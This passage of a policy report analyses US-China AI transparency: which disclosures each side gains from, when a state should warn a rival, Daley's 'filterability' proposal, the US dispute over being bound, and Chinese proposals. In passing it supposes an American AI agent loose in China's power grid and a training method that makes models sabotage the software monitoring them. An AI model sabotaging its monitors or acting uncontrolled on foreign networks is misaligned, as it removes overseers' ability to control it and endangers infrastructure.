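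| Disclosure | Who would learn more | Who could use it more | Can the receiver check it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Probably the United States | Whichever side is in danger | Yes, if the incident reaches its own networks | Both gain |
| Clusters and training runs | United States about chips, China about training | United States, through export controls | Buildings yes, training runs mostly no | China has more reason to refuse chip lists |
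| Dangerous-capability results | China | Both, mainly for defence | United States for open-weight models; China hardly at all | Both can gain if dangerous details stay out |
| Military AI: rules | United States | Neither, much | Only where the rule affects visible behaviour | Small gain for both |
| Military AI: test results | Both | Both, mainly for attack | No | Both have good reason to refuse |
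| Weights and training methods | China | China | Weights yes, methods partly | The United States loses |

The ratings for chips and open-weight models depend on current policy. If Washington lifted its chip controls, it would gain less from a list of Chinese chips. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the United States would lose much of its advantage in checking test results.

### Why a state might warn its rival

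A deal works only if it leaves both sides better off, but they don't have to learn the same amount. For example, the side that sends an incident notice can gain without learning anything from it.

In the earlier example of the American agent in the Chinese power grid, suppose that warning China would do the United States 10 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets. Without a warning, there is a 40% chance that China retaliates, which would do the United States 100 units of harm. A warning lowers that chance to 10%. This reduces the expected harm from retaliation by 30 units, so the United States is 20 units better off on average, and China gains time to disconnect its equipment. Both governments could reasonably agree to the exchange, even though all the information goes to China.

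A warning can also prevent a rival's accident from harming the sender. In the early 1960s American officials publicly described the locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, partly hoping the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. But in the 1990s the Clinton administration reportedly declined to share such locks with China, because the designs might have revealed too much about American weapons.

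An August 2026 analysis by Daley identifies a weakness in this reasoning, which is that the leader has little motive to give warning if a lead in AI is decisive. Suppose an American company discovers that a promising training method makes models sabotage the software that monitors them. Telling China would cut the chance of a serious Chinese accident from 20% to 5%. If the accident would do 100 units of harm to the United States, the warning would prevent 15 units of expected harm. Washington should send it even if it also gave away 5 units' worth of hints about the method.

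Now suppose American officials believe that whichever country develops the method first will dominate the other for decades, and they value that at 200 units. If a warning has even a 10% chance of losing them the lead, the expected loss is 20 units, and they will probably stay silent. The danger from a Chinese accident is the same in both cases. Only the officials' belief about the value of winning has changed, and they could easily be wrong about it. The problem is worst for warnings about a new method, which the rival may not discover by itself. The leader gains less by staying silent about an agent loose on Chinese networks, because China may find it anyway.

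Daley also warns that the data a state provides to prove compliance can reveal secrets. A full record of a data centre's power use might prove that a training run stayed within an agreed limit, but it could also show when the run started, how often it failed and how efficiently the company used its chips. At one reading a second, a 30-day record has about 2.6 million readings, and a rival with good AI may find patterns in it that the owner never noticed. A country that had already collected other information about the site would find even more.

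Daley's answer is to require "filterability", which would mean that what proves compliance can be separated from what gives away secrets. A monthly "yes" or "no" on whether any run exceeded the limit conveys at most one bit, or 12 bits a year. The sensor at the Soviet missile plant worked in a similar way.

But each side would distrust a filter built by the other. If China builds it, American officials will suspect that it always reports compliance. If the United States builds it, Chinese officials will suspect that it secretly sends the full record to Washington. The two could build it together, or each could choose parts at random from a common supply, but this would be difficult with AI chips because few people fully understand them. Filtering also can't help with a disclosure that is dangerous in itself, such as the failure rate of a targeting program, and it doesn't give a leader who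 expects to win any more reason to warn the loser.

### The American dispute over being bound

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank long sceptical of arms control, argued in July 2026 that AI agreements would bind the United States more than China. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports this worry because it grew after Moscow joined a ban on such weapons.

In the earlier example, a state should cheat if the chance of discovery is below 25%. The same rule could apply to a limit on AI training. An American company that secretly broke the limit would risk exposure by employees, journalists, courts and Congress. A Chinese company might run a smaller risk, especially if its government had approved the violation. If the chance of discovery were 80% in the United States and 20% in China, the United States would comply and China would cheat.

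However, American commitments are less firm than this suggests. The developers Zhu studied weakened or dropped many of their safety commitments, often without saying so clearly. The United States also left the Open Skies Treaty once its leaders decided it no longer served their interests. American openness makes it harder to cheat secretly, but it does little to stop a president from withdrawing from an agreement.

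The sceptics' case is also much stronger against limits than against disclosure, because a state that secretly exceeds a limit gets a more powerful model. Concealing an accident spares a state some embarrassment but doesn't make it stronger, and its rival gives up nothing by reporting its own accidents. Declarations of clusters and training runs are riskier, because if one side's list is honest and the other's is false, the honest side could end up worse informed than before.

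In May 2026, the Center for a New American Security argued for talks on military AI. Talks can at least help each side find out what the other means by its words, which is badly needed for the Shenzhen understanding. American and Chinese officers could compare what counts as a "major" military action without revealing how any weapon works. A shared definition would make an accidental violation less likely and give the other side a clearer basis for complaint, though sceptics could reasonably reply that it won't stop a government from breaking the rule in a war.

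Some former American officials make a more self-interested argument. They say in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This may persuade an American who thinks talks are a favour to Beijing, but it will sound quite different to the Chinese officers who have argued for years that the stronger side uses calls for transparency to find weaknesses. American officials have to convince both audiences, and each can read what they tell the other.

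### What Chinese experts have proposed

Some Chinese specialists support openness about AI rather than treating it as a concession. In Venice in September 2024, the Tsinghua University computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Western colleagues in calling for an international body to prepare for AI emergencies. Its members would adopt a minimum set of precautions, including model registration, disclosure, and "tripwires" (warning signs that would trigger further action). The scientists also wanted research on how states could verify each other's safety claims.

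This nearly reverses Lu Yin's argument that trust must come before openness, because governments would need less trust to begin with if the research succeeded. But Yao and Zhang are prominent scientists with no command over the PLA, so their signatures show that respected people in China support such measures, not that Beijing would accept them.

The Chinese government's proposals mostly concern institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Registration with an international body would let countries without advanced AI see the information, and might reassure Beijing that Washington was not the only judge. It would also spread American secrets more widely than a bilateral exchange would. Washington had this worry, among others, about Open Skies and the French satellite agency.

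In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, China called for keeping weapons under human control and asked the major powers not to use AI to seek "absolute military advantage". The second request would mainly constrain whichever country is ahead. The paper set out principles for how armed forces should behave, but it did not propose figures for them to exchange or a way for rivals to check compliance.
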